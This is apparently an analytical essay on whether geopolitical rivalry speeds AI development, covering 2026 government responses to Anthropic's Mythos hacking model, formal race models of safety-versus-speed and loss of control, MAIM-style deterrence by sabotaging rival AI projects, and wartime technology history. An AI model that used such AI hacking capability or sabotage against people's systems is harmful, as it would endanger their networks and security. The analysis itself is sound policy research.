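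The claim about rank has not come true in any way that outsiders can check. The United States was fighting Iran in April 2026, which fits the scenario's rule that a current crisis ranks first, but almost any account would put a war first. Evidence for second place would have to show that AI had overtaken lasting goals such as nuclear deterrence. The closest evidence is the consensus on AI leadership that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, reported in September, but it concerned AI in general rather than hacking.

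CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He was comparing the power of the two technologies, which doesn't show that AI ranked as high as the nuclear deterrent among US military priorities. The administration did not offer to give up any nuclear weapons for AI.

The scenario appears to have correctly predicted the direction of change but underestimated its speed. Its two numbers remain guesses. February 2027 has not arrived, so the later steps could still happen on time.

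### Other reasons for the response

Anthropic had much to gain from official alarm. Technology Magazine's *Inside the Talks Between Anthropic CEO and the White House* quotes the company calling the new cyber capabilities "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead" in AI. Anthropic also briefed officials personally and offered national security customers free help. This lobbying probably made officials pay attention sooner, but it does not explain their continued interest well, because the NSA ran its own tests and Britain's AI Security Institute had independently found that Mythos could take over a simulated company network. Anthropic also ended the year still banned from the Pentagon, which would be unlikely if it had great influence over the government.

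The administration may have acted partly out of fear of attacks on banks and the wider financial system. Bessent was one of the two officials who met Amodei in April, and the June order gave the Treasury a share of the work on secure deployment. That fear could explain why the Treasury was involved in a question of military technology, but not why the NSA was examining the networks of four foreign rivals.

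Personal hostility explains much of the ban. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and when the New York Times asked Michael in May whether the company could do anything to regain favour, he answered "not at the Department of War". Because the Pentagon was still willing to buy AI from other companies, its refusal to deal with Anthropic is weaker evidence that it considered AI a low priority. The NSA's use of Mythos is stronger evidence that AI was a high priority, since the agency needed the model enough to use it despite the feud.

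The hardest explanation to rule out is that AI was already becoming a higher military priority. Hegseth had ordered an "AI-first" force in January, three months before Mythos, and planners had begun work on the huge AI request for fiscal 2027 long before that. When the Pentagon signed eight companies in May to supply AI for its classified networks, it was partly replacing Anthropic. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company can change from month to month. All of this would probably have happened without Mythos. The Cyber Command task force and the June export controls are harder to explain that way, because both were responses to models with these particular skills.

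### A higher rank for AI or for cyber defence?

Much of what officials said about Mythos concerned network security. Michael's "national security moment" was about making sure US networks were "hardened up", and he explicitly separated it from the Pentagon's purchases of AI. A government could respond to Mythos by giving more priority to cyber defence but no more to AI.

Some of the response would have made sense even if the threat had not involved AI. If a foreign spy service had suddenly become much better at finding flaws by hand, the NSA would also have tested military networks more urgently, and the Five Eyes might have issued a similar warning. But the NSA also used AI to search for weaknesses in foreign networks, and the task force planned to run frontier models on top secret systems. These steps suggest that AI's hacking ability raised the priority of AI itself, at least inside the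 two organisations that Rudd leads.

There is less evidence that cyber defence became a higher priority across the government. A serious effort to protect the country's networks would have started with the agencies and companies that run or defend them. But the NSA got Mythos before CISA did, and the White House at first blocked access for about 70 companies that could have used it to find their own flaws. The administration had also reduced CISA's capacity over the previous year. Officials seem to have given more weight to intelligence work and military networks than to hospitals, ports and water systems, though the June order and the wider access that followed partly corrected this.

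On December 1 Anthropic began offering a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to approved cybersecurity teams in the US public sector through a government cloud service. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in the earlier pilot had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. A single analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants have fixed. It expects checking reports to become the bottleneck and advises managers to assign more people to checking and repairs.

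## Formal models: when rivalry speeds development and when it does not

Formal models are one way to study what a government or company would do without a rival, such as whether President Trump would have kept the safety review he dropped in May 2026. A modeller writes down what each rival wants, knows and can do, works out their best choices, and then removes the rival. The answers depend on the assumptions, so models are most useful for finding which assumptions determine whether rivalry speeds development.

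### Richardson's arms race

The best-known early model comes from the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, who set it out in *Arms and Insecurity* (1949). State X has x units of arms and State Y has y units. Their stocks change over time, t, as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + p

dy/dt = lx − by + q

- k is the strength of X's reaction to Y's arms, and l the strength of Y's reaction to X's.
- a and b are "fatigue", the degree to which the cost of existing arms holds back further building in X and Y.
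- p and q are the grievances or ambitions that would make X and Y arm even against a defenceless neighbour.

The build-up levels off if ab is greater than kl. Suppose X adds one unit of arms. Y eventually responds with l/b units, and X answers each of those with k/a units, so each full round is kl/(ab) times as large as the one before. The rounds shrink toward zero if that ratio is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1.

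If k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and p and q are 10, both states end up with 10 units. If neither reacted to the other (k and l both zero), each would stop at 5, so rivalry accounts for half of the weapons. An air force that replaces its old jets whatever its neighbour does, for example, has a k of zero. If k and l were 3, kl would be 9 and ab only 4, and arms levels would never settle.

The states in Richardson's model react out of habit and do not plan ahead, and neither can win. The model fits a contest over numbers of warships better than one over AI, where companies and governments spend money now because they hope to reach a goal before their rivals.

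### A race for one prize

Economists began to model such contests in the late 1970s, with patents in mind. Glenn Loury (1979) and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) studied contestants who each choose how hard to work on an invention that only the first inventor profits from. A simple version has five quantities:

- h is the contestant's success rate per year. A rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years.
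- ch²/2 is the yearly cost of keeping up that rate, where c is a constant. Doubling the rate costs four times as much.
- V is the value of the prize.
- g is the rival's success rate.
- r is the discount rate, which makes a later prize worth less.

The contestant chooses h to make this as large as possible:

(hV − ch²/2) ÷ (h + g + r)

The top line is the expected gain per year while the race lasts. The bottom line is the rate at which that stream of gains ends or loses value, because the contestant wins, the rival wins or time passes. The best choice is:

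h = √((g + r)² + 2(g + r)V/c) − (g + r)

If V/c is 1 and r is 0.05, a contestant with no rival chooses a rate of 0.27, and the invention takes about 3.7 years on average. If an identical second contestant joins and both keep to 0.27, the combined rate is 0.54 and the average wait falls to 1.85 years. But each can now lose to the other, so each raises its rate. The best response to a rival at 0.27 is 0.54, the best response to 0.54 is 0.65, and the two settle at 0.68 each, which cuts the average wait to 0.73 years.

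Adding a second team therefore halves the wait, and racing cuts it by a further factor of about 2.5. Only the second effect depends on rivalry, because a single owner could also run two teams. In this example, the owner would choose a rate of 0.20 for each team and wait 2.5 years. The joint project would be worth 0.80 of the prize, compared with 0.64 for the two racers' positions combined. The racers finish much earlier, but part of their spending only improves each one's chance of beating the other.

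How much an extra rival speeds up development depends on when the contestants pay. In Lee and Wilde's model they pay every year until one of them wins, whereas in Loury's they pay once at the start, as a company does when it builds a data centre. The table applies both rules to the example.

| Contestants | Rate of each, paying yearly | Wait (years) | Rate of each, paying once | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
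| 1 | 0.27 | 3.70 | 0.34 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first rival makes by far the largest difference. If three American companies are already racing and a Chinese company joins, each American company works only about 7% harder if companies pay yearly, and about 8% less hard if they pay at the start. The invention still arrives sooner, but mostly because one more team is trying. This is a reason to doubt that a Chinese rival does much to speed up American companies that already have strong domestic rivals.

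Governments can have a larger effect by changing the prize or the cost. With three contestants who pay yearly, doubling the ratio of prize to cost (V/c) cuts the wait from 0.41 to 0.21 years. Fear of China would therefore speed up AI most if it led Washington to provide money, electricity or permits that the companies could not otherwise get.

The example also assumes that the loser gets nothing, which is a poor description of AI. In the 2026 hacking tests, open models trailed the best closed ones by only months. If the loser of the two-way race still gets half the prize's value, each contestant slows to 0.39 and the wait rises from 0.73 to 1.29 years. If the loser gets 90% of the value, each slows to 0.20, and the race is as slow as the joint project. A short-lived cyber advantage is therefore a weaker reason to race than a permanent one, unless its holder can turn it into a lasting advantage.

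### When a rival adds little, or slows things down

In the simple race, nobody is ever ahead. Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985 and 1987) were among the economists who added stages, so that contestants could see who was leading. Suppose the invention takes two breakthroughs, and the leader has made one and the laggard none. With the same numbers as before, the leader works at a rate of 0.43 and the laggard at 0.25. If the laggard catches up, both rates rise to 0.68. Both work more slowly before then because the leader can ease off a little and the laggard has less to work for.

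The laggard's position is worth only about 7% of the prize. If staying in the race has a fixed cost above that, such as a new chip factory, the laggard is better off giving up. The leader then drops back to 0.27, and the expected time to finish rises from 1.7 years to 3.7. On this logic, a large American lead would slow American AI, and export controls that widened the lead could do the same.

Secrecy wastes some of the second team's work. When two laboratories hide their results, one may spend months on an idea the other has already found useless. In the extreme case, where the second team only repeats the first team's work, the race in the example would take 1.47 years instead of 0.73 at the same effort. That is still less time than a contestant working alone would take, because each side is hurrying.

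Only severe sabotage can undo the whole gain. If both contestants kept working at 0.68, each would have to cut the other's success rate by 60% to cancel the effect of racing, and by 80% to make the invention arrive as late as it would with no rival. The sabotage Dean forecast for 2027 would be too mild to reverse the result.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), unlike in the patent models, an invention can be dangerous. Much of the later work on AI races starts from this paper's model. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

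A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team wins with probability 1/n and would then face an extra disaster risk of ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. The two balance when:

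s = μ ÷ (en)

If that is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity both lower s. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
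|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is generally more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that knows nothing cannot tell whether it needs to. When skill matters little and enmity is low, however, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. When skill matters more, adding teams can even reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking large risks.

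This model does not include when AI is developed. One team always builds it, no team can wait, and a team can get ahead only by being less careful than the others. The model supports the claim that rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but it cannot show that rivalry makes AI arrive earlier.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing to deploy a technology. Both start with limited knowledge of it, and each has a fixed chance of learning more in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. Because e is below 1, losing is always better than a disaster.

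A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to its rival, usually waits to deploy until it has caught up. A hostile state that is only a little behind gambles by cutting corners, because that is its only chance to win. The race between such a pair becomes safer once the laggard catches up. Rivalry can thus delay or hasten deployment, depending on the size of the gap and how bad each side thinks losing would be.

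Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one of the draft's numerical examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above 17% the laggard holds back, and above about 20% the leader does too. An improvement that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the laggard would deploy its most powerful version again. Large improvements do not have this effect.

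A laggard becomes discouraged in the patent models but gambles in the model by Stafford and colleagues. These results need not contradict each other, because cutting corners costs much less than building a chip factory. A behavioural experiment gives some support to the prediction that laggards gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. But this finding was exploratory, and the preregistered comparison between risk levels showed no clear effect. A game between volunteers is also weak evidence about governments.

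*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that a leader could offer a dangerous laggard. The leader shares some technical discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the risky technology. This bargain can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leadership are high, whether it holds depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard.

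### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026) modeled speed and danger together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power goes to making its AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but a company that arrives late is less likely to win the commercial prize.

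Gan compares the reduction in danger that would make it worthwhile to wait one more month. If a single rule bound all the companies, they would accept another month whenever it lowered the cumulative danger by more than r, the monthly discount rate. A racing company wants a reduction of at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what all the companies stand to gain. Gan uses three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, which gives a threshold of 8.25% a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The threshold includes Nr rather than r because each company counts only its own third of the danger it adds for everyone. The rest of the increase comes from the contest for the prize.

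| Arrangement | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set κ so that three racing companies would behave that way, so neither figure is a prediction. The model adds the comparison with the other rows, but it is sensitive to its starting assumptions. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies choose the assumed speed. The players are also companies in one country, so the table doesn't directly show what a foreign rival adds.

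Two of Gan's other results agree with the simpler models. If every company published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule, much as the race for one prize slows when the loser can copy the winner. Real publication comes late and also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies raced harder, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%, compared with 6% under a common rule. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of offsetting behaviour.

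### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Much of the argument about whether the United States and China could slow down together is about which of two simple games they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. A promise to pause needs enforcement in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the assurance game it is enough for each side to be confident that the other will keep its word.

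*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, showed how one game turns into the other. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, and an AI catastrophe −9 to both sides. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one state's expected payoff at two levels of catastrophic risk.

| What happens | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
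|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state builds | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |

At 5%, building is better in either case: 0.50 beats 0, and −0.45 beats −1.40. That is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worse than a joint pause, so the states are in an assurance game. The change comes at a risk of:

W ÷ (W + D)

W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from a catastrophe. In the table, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk would be enough. The formula does not include how bad it is to lose the race, so even if losing to China would be terrible, as is commonly argued, that alone does not turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

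Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reached a similar conclusion from the premises of those who want to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it risks a great-power war and loss of control, so a state that puts survival first should prefer mutual restraint.

In the assurance game, two states can still race even though both would rather stop. At 20% risk, a state that expects its rival to build does better by building too, with a payoff of −1.80 instead of −2.60. Mutual restraint also requires the states to agree about the danger. If Beijing puts the risk at 5% and Washington at 20%, Beijing builds whatever Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, builds too.

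The essay holds the risk constant, but racing may also raise it, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. Suppose the risk is 20% when one state builds alone but 30% when two states rush. The payoff when both build falls to −2.70, slightly worse than letting the rival build alone, so each state would do best to pause regardless of what the other did. Small changes in assumptions produce three different answers.

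*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states race and when they pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies the harm from losing control, the gap between the states, the advantage to the winner and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If the states think losing control would do little harm, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they think the harm would be great enough, both pause without an agreement. Intermediate cases include the assurance game and one in which the leader pauses while the laggard sees a chance and races. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

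*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), is more pessimistic. In its model, two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. They accelerate if the advantage of arriving first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic version assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, which rules out the joint pause on which the LessWrong essay depends. The two models therefore disagree partly because states have different choices in each. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study (Root, 2026), builds a series of such games and finds that adding shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

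Some models come close to assuming their conclusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows capability and the payoff includes no penalty for a catastrophe, so each country has no reason to be careful and cuts safety work to the minimum. Greater rivalry also does not make a country try harder in this model. A larger ψ means a rival's progress does more harm, but an extra unit of a country's own capability is worth 1 whatever ψ is.

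### Pacing, secrecy and trust

Real rivals make repeated choices. They watch each other for years and can speed up again if the other side cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two companies that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed u, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

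The outcome depends on λ, a single rate that summarises how dangerous a race would be:

- If λ is below (1 − u)(α − β), only racing is stable. Even two companies that trusted each other would earn more by racing together.
- If λ lies between (1 − u)(α − β) and (1 − u)α, they may end up racing or keeping pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − u)α, steady racing is no longer stable, because a company would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never did.

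With α = 2, β = 1 and u = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, because a company then gives up less by keeping to the safe pace. Between the boundaries, the threat of a renewed race can keep both companies at that pace as long as neither has cheated.

Secrecy weakens this threat. AI companies often have internal models more advanced than the ones they sell, and a company that secretly breaks a deal can build up a lead before its rival notices. In much of the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if new models become public quickly. Fudenberg and Koh wrote mainly about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China, where hiding a project would presumably be easier.

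*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, models two companies that cannot resume development once they stop. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a limited level of risk, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster strikes, because a company that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on unaware. They may also race to disaster if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who would never stop. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse by tempting each company to wait for the other to stop first, although very fast detection solves this problem.

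These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more knowledge increases the danger. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once, so all they can learn is how hard they need to push, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to a rival's restraint with their own if they can see it. The later models are a better guide to a contest that lasts years, and they imply that verification matters more than goodwill.

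### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals that cannot trust each other to slow down might force each other to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing a dangerous lead in AI would sabotage the project, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Because each side would expect this, neither would try for the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM may soon exist and deny that they are calling for attacks, but they also propose ways to make it stable.

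The threat of sabotage works by lowering the expected value of racing. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and would be worth 3 if it succeeded. Its owner should go ahead if the chance of escaping sabotage exceeds one in three, so rivals would have to stop such projects more than two times in three to deter them. If success were worth 30, they would have to stop them more than 29 times in 30. Deterrence therefore requires more reliable sabotage when states believe superintelligence would be more decisive.

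*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what else this kind of deterrence needs: a clear line that nobody may cross, a way to detect violations, the ability to sabotage a project, and leaders willing to order the sabotage. The steps by which a company improves a model are harder to count than warheads. AI projects would also need security strong enough to keep criminals from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival state spy on it and sabotage it.

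*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, raises two further problems. Karl Mueller points out that a victim may be unable to tell who carried out a cyberattack or covert sabotage, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. He also argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, a rival's AGI would be less dangerous than MAIM assumes, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop it would be hard to justify. But a government that did not share his view might still attack.

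Slowing the race could also have drawbacks. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness does help, as Kreps argues, but it helps by making it safe to slow down.

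*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing because both sides would slow down, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. Escalation would be more likely if a cyber advantage helped states defend their own AI projects as well as attack others'. If both sides cut their main AI sites off from outside networks, as China does in *AI 2027*, the only threat left might be a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

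## Historical and econometric evidence: has military rivalry sped up technology before?

Military rivalry has often led governments to spend more on technology, but higher spending does not necessarily speed up progress. Governments can use the extra money to hire more researchers and build more laboratories, but it can also raise the pay of people already working on the problem or draw researchers away from other work. Even when a project succeeds, the same invention might have arrived almost as soon without a rival.

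Governments tend to fund industries that already look promising, so research funding and inventions can rise together even if the funding has no effect. Three studies avoid this problem by examining military or space funding that industries received for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

### Defence money and company research

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied whether government research money replaces companies' own research or encourages it. They compared industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, over about two decades, and also followed individual French firms.

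The method uses changes in a country's total defence research spending, which often follow world events such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of September 11, 2001. For example, if aerospace usually receives 40% of a country's defence research money and food processing receives none, the predicted increase from a $1 billion rise after an attack is $400 million for aerospace and nothing for food processing. If aerospace companies then increase their own research faster than food companies do, the defence money is a likely cause, because the attack had nothing to do with aircraft makers' research plans.

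In a 2019 working-paper version of the study, 10% more government-funded research led to an estimated 4.3% more privately funded research. The effect on productivity was much smaller. A very large increase in defence research, equal to 1% of an industry's output, would raise productivity growth of 1% a year to about 1.08%.

Moretti and colleagues also found that government research in one country raised private research in the same industry in other countries. On that evidence, an American military programme could speed up research at foreign companies as well as American ones. But the study covered OECD countries, which do not include China, and export controls are meant to block this kind of benefit.

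The study's estimates cannot easily separate the effects of defence research from those of weapons orders, because the two usually grow together and companies may do more research in the hope of winning orders. They also measure only what defence spending does once a government has decided on it, not how much of that spending was a response to a rival.

### American research in the Second World War

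*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies a much larger shock, the wartime research spending of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). President Roosevelt set up the office in 1941 under the engineer Vannevar Bush. It spent roughly half a billion dollars on contracts with companies and universities for radar, medicines, fuses and dozens of other wartime needs.

Gross and Sampat traced the inventions OSRD had funded and compared counties within the same field of technology. In electronics, for instance, the agency had funded a large share of the wartime patents in some counties and hardly any in others. If inventors in both kinds of county had patented at similar rates before the war and those rates then diverged, the wartime money is a plausible reason.

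The heavily funded places pulled ahead, with more patents, more high-tech start-ups and more jobs. Their lead lasted until at least the 1970s, although OSRD closed in 1947. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to clustering, in which inventors and companies settle near others in the same field and learn from them.

However, OSRD tended to choose the strongest laboratories, and Cold War defence contracts later went to many of the same places. Comparing pre-war trends accounts for the initial selection better than for the later contracts. Some clusters may also have grown by attracting inventors from elsewhere, which would make the national gain smaller than the local one. The study also mostly shows where Americans invented things after the war, not how soon they invented them.

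Penicillin is better evidence that war can speed up technology. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but in 1941 doctors still had barely enough to treat a handful of patients. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, American companies were making enough for the Allied wounded, with money and coordination from the government. The science already existed, but the war made it urgent to work out mass production.

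The Second World War also slowed some innovation and production. The US Patent Office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, and Gross found in a separate study that these orders made it harder for later inventors to build on the hidden work. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economic historian Alexander Field argues that productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948 because factories had to switch to unfamiliar products, cope with shortages, and then switch back. Mobilization can therefore speed up a military technology such as radar while making a country less efficient at producing other goods.

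In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too freely from the war. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023), they argue that OSRD's broad portfolio is a better model for some current problems than the single giant project that politicians usually invoke.

### The space race and local growth

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States created NASA, and in 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing within the decade. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9% to 4.4% of federal spending. Contractors employed 30,500 people on NASA projects in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965.

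Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, examined how the space race affected American manufacturing between 1947 and 1992. Because NASA was in a hurry, it gave contracts to companies that already had useful skills, so a simple comparison would count growth that was coming anyway as an effect of NASA's spending. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space programme needed. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find which industries in which counties had the right skills before the space race. They then compared those industries with others before and after the NASA money arrived.

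The Soviet reports matter because NASA's purchases might have reflected what promising American firms had to offer. The two groups of industries were also growing at similar rates before the space race, which makes it more likely that the money caused the later difference.

Industries with space skills grew by 35–50% more than others in employment, capital and output, according to *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview with two economists. But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Companies became larger without becoming clearly more productive, and the effects were not much greater by the early 1990s.

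Florida State University (2026) reports that each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. An earlier draft, Kantor and Whalley (2023), put the NASA figure at $1.60. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely on the exact number. In both versions, spending on the moon programme did no more for the economy than other public spending. Neither version captures benefits outside manufacturing, such as those from weather satellites, or research in universities and NASA's own centres.

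The space race nevertheless sped up spaceflight itself. No company was going to send people to the moon for profit, and the United States went from its first crewed flight to a landing in just over eight years. Kantor attributes this speed to engineers combining existing ideas and developing them faster, without adding much new knowledge.

After the United States won the race to the Moon, NASA's share of federal spending fell to 1.92% in 1970 and to 1% or less from 1975, and the last three planned landings never took place. This slowdown is good evidence that competition with the Soviet Union had sped up the American effort. However, the Soviet effort shows that a race does not guarantee speed. Soviet leaders committed to a landing only in 1964, their rocket designers feuded, and their giant N1 rocket failed in all four of its test launches.

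### The Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone

In 1939 refugee physicists, fearing that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt. The president approved research that October because he thought the United States could not risk letting Hitler get there first, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010). Fear of Germany was enough to start the work but did not make it fast. The first grant was only $6,000, and not much happened for two years.

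Work sped up once scientists became convinced that a bomb was feasible. James Conant, one of Bush's senior colleagues, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. But when he was shown plans for an effective weapon in September 1941, he replied that "we must do it first" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Moving Forward*, 2014). In October Roosevelt told Bush to move quickly but not to start production without his approval. A scientific committee then estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million.

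In March 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Bush wrote to Roosevelt that the country might already be in a race with its enemies. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the project had been short of money and had no deadlines, but by that spring it had plenty of money and was short of time.

To save time, the Manhattan Project's managers pursued several ways of making bomb material at once instead of waiting to find out which was best. They began building an enormous uranium plant before anyone had a satisfactory version of its key component, a fine metal filter. The project cost about $2 billion, more than twenty times what the federal government had spent on all research in 1940. It is hard to imagine Congress paying that in peacetime, so this is the strongest case of rivalry speeding up a technology, probably by years.

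But by the time the American bomb project sped up, it had little real competition from Germany. In mid-1942, when the American physicist Arthur Compton was warning that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943, Germany was deciding that a bomb would take too much effort. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not rely on indirect evidence. In November 1944 an Allied scientific team in Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

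Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear there was no race with Germany to build an atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the work than after the German surrender in May 1945.

Until late 1944, the Americans did not slow down because they were not sure that their rival had. After that, they had other reasons to continue: the war with Japan, a huge investment with nothing yet to show for it, and, for some officials, the prospect of a stronger position in dealing with the Soviet Union. A programme may therefore need a real or supposed rival to start, but not to continue.

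Fear alone does not explain the result either. Gosling points out that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all did atomic research during the war, and all of them had dangerous enemies. Only the United States had money and industry to spare and a homeland out of reach of enemy bombers.

### The missile gap

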